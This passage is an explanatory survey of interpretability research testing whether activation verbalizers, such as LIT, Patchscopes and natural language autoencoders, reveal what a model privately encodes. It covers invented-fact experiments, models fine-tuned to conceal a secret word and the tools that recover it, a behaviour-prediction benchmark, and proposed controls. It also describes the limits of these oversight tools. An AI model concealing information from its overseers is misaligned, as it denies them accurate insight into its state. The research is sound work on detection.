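If the translator is a copy of the system it describes, both have learned the same facts, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them supplied it. Li and colleagues therefore invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained only the system, not the translator, on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fit stereotypes about the names. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The results are averages over six attributes.

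| Facts learned by the target model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the target had learned shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched the shuffled facts. Patchscopes' 0.12 comes mostly from sports and board games, where there are few possible answers, so its many outputs could easily include the right one.

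In the most telling experiment, Li and colleagues trained the translator, instead of the target, on made-up facts. They used a new set of facts with more people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, then applied the translator to a target that had never learned them.

| Who had learned the new set of facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target and translator | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Translator only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

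In the second row, the target had not learned the facts, so a translator that reported only what the target encoded should have done no better than guessing. But both methods did about as well as when the target had learned them. Guessing explains part of each score because there were so few possible answers, but it doesn't explain why training the target on the facts didn't improve the scores.

### What a tie with the baseline does not show

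LIT's tie with the text-only model shows that this test can't detect privileged information, because a model can pass it without having any. LIT still used the activations, since it never received the text and must have got the name of the country or athlete from them. Although the two models had equal averages, LIT did better on athletes and worse on foods.

The experiment with invented people is stronger evidence of a failure, but its scores of zero have two possible explanations. LIT may have been unable to express facts it had never learned, or the activations may not have contained those facts in an accessible form. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the new set of facts, and it was right only about 25% of the time. Given how few answers were possible, this is weak evidence that the activations contained the facts. The models were also small, and the study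 did not include natural language autoencoders.

Denamganaï gives a general reason why such tests need claims that the input does not settle. Let Y be whether a certain claim about the input is true, and let I(Y; ·) be the amount of information that something contains about Y. A given model computes its activation from the input, and the verbalizer computes its description from the activation. Each step can lose information about Y but cannot add any:

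I(Y; description) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; input).

A description therefore cannot be more accurate than an ideal reader of the picture about whether it contains a dog. It could be more accurate than an imperfect reader, such as a vision-language model that makes poor use of its own image tokens, without revealing anything that was not in the picture. But whether the classifier treated pale sand as snow depends on the classifier as well as the picture, so a description could tell even an ideal reader something new about that.

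### The same text in models with different secrets

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* ran this kind of control with models trained to conceal a secret word. Each model had three versions, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three processed the same text, which contained none of these words, and the same verbalizer described their activations. The verbalizer named the version's own word at 12–25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was identical, the verbalizer's ability to recover the input and its general knowledge can't explain the difference.

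Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation for the same input,

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original),

and had the verbalizer describe the difference. Subtraction removes much of what the input contributes to both. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the preceding text is the same in every conversation.

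These results show that verbalizers can convey privileged information. They don't contradict Li and colleagues' results, because the task here is easier. The verbalizer has learned the word "moon" and only has to report that the concept is unusually active, rather than report a fact it has never encountered. This suggests that a translator for an image classifier may correctly report that the classifier encodes "snow" but fail on a texture that people have no name for.

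### Do descriptions help predict behaviour?

Another test for privileged information is whether a description helps someone predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) built CHIVE, a program that collects test cases from real conversations. One AI model looks for odd behaviour in another model's responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

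When Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min), it said in 26 of 30 responses that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The actual range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of a tool. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, and a sparse autoencoder with labelled directions.

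None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and having an AI agent optimize the prompts and settings overnight did not change it. The descriptions did influence Opus's answers, but the cases where they helped were balanced by cases where they misled it or missed the relevant information.

The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But among claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of cases. For the function above, they might mention ranges and parameter names without connecting either to the mistake.

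This differs from the secret words because fine-tuning on a secret activates a concept that appears nowhere in the text, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the investigator needs to know which part mattered. The wolf classifier has the same problem, because snow is visible in most of its wolf pictures and a description that mentions snow would not show that the answer depends on it.

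Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged information with a different method. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. They then swapped the models' roles and trained both to predict Llama's behaviour. A model that could draw on its own internal state should have predicted itself better than the other model did, but there was no difference.

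These null results have limits. The tools could read activations but not change them, because changing activations would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do, since some effects may be unpredictable without trying the edit. Every case also has a cause that someone can find by editing the prompt, but investigators most need these tools when no such edit exists.

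A common defence of verbalizers is that they suggest hypotheses for people to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had done this. In one, Claude answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions led researchers to faulty training data. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. These cases therefore don't show that investigators needed the autoencoder, though it could still help, because a guess with some evidence behind it is worth more than one without.

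### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld give an example of a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of "sorry" alone. A false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class could score as well as the claim about bad news if it had the same effect on the reconstruction.

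They contrast this with an intervention on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Researchers suspected that it had first represented Texas, so they suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if Texas had played no part in the original answer.

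Šekrst and Geld recommend separating claims that identify a state from claims about its role, and testing a sample of the role claims by changing the state. For the wolf classifier, "pale ground at the bottom of the picture" could identify the activation, but "the pale ground made it answer 'Wolf'" would need to be tested by changing that activation. They also point out that when a model may be hiding something, there is often no other method to check a description against.

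### Controls for descriptions of scenes

A study that claims to read a visual system's representation into words would need at least these controls:

- **The picture without the activation.** A strong vision-language model, and ideally the translator itself, should describe the same pictures without access to the system. Only what the translator adds to these descriptions can count as privileged information.
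- **An activation from another picture.** If the description is just as convincing with the wrong activation, the translator is relying on what pictures usually contain.
- **The same picture in different systems.** Researchers could train one classifier to rely on snow and another on the shape of the muzzle. The descriptions should differ in the right way when both classifiers receive the same picture.
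- **Different knowledge in system and translator.** Researchers could teach the system names for unfamiliar objects that the translator has never learned, and then do the reverse. A translator that names the objects when only it has learned them is not describing the system.
- **Prediction of edits.** Someone with the picture, the system's answer and the description should predict the effect of replacing the snow with grass better than someone without the description.
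- **Intervention on the state.** If the description states that encoded snow led to "Wolf", removing that part of the activation should change the answer more than a random change of the same size.

Researchers would plant the difference between the classifiers, just as they planted the secret words in the models. A planted difference may be easier to find than a cue that a network picked up by accident. The study should therefore also include ordinary classifiers and unplanned mistakes, and use edited pictures to establish what caused the mistakes.
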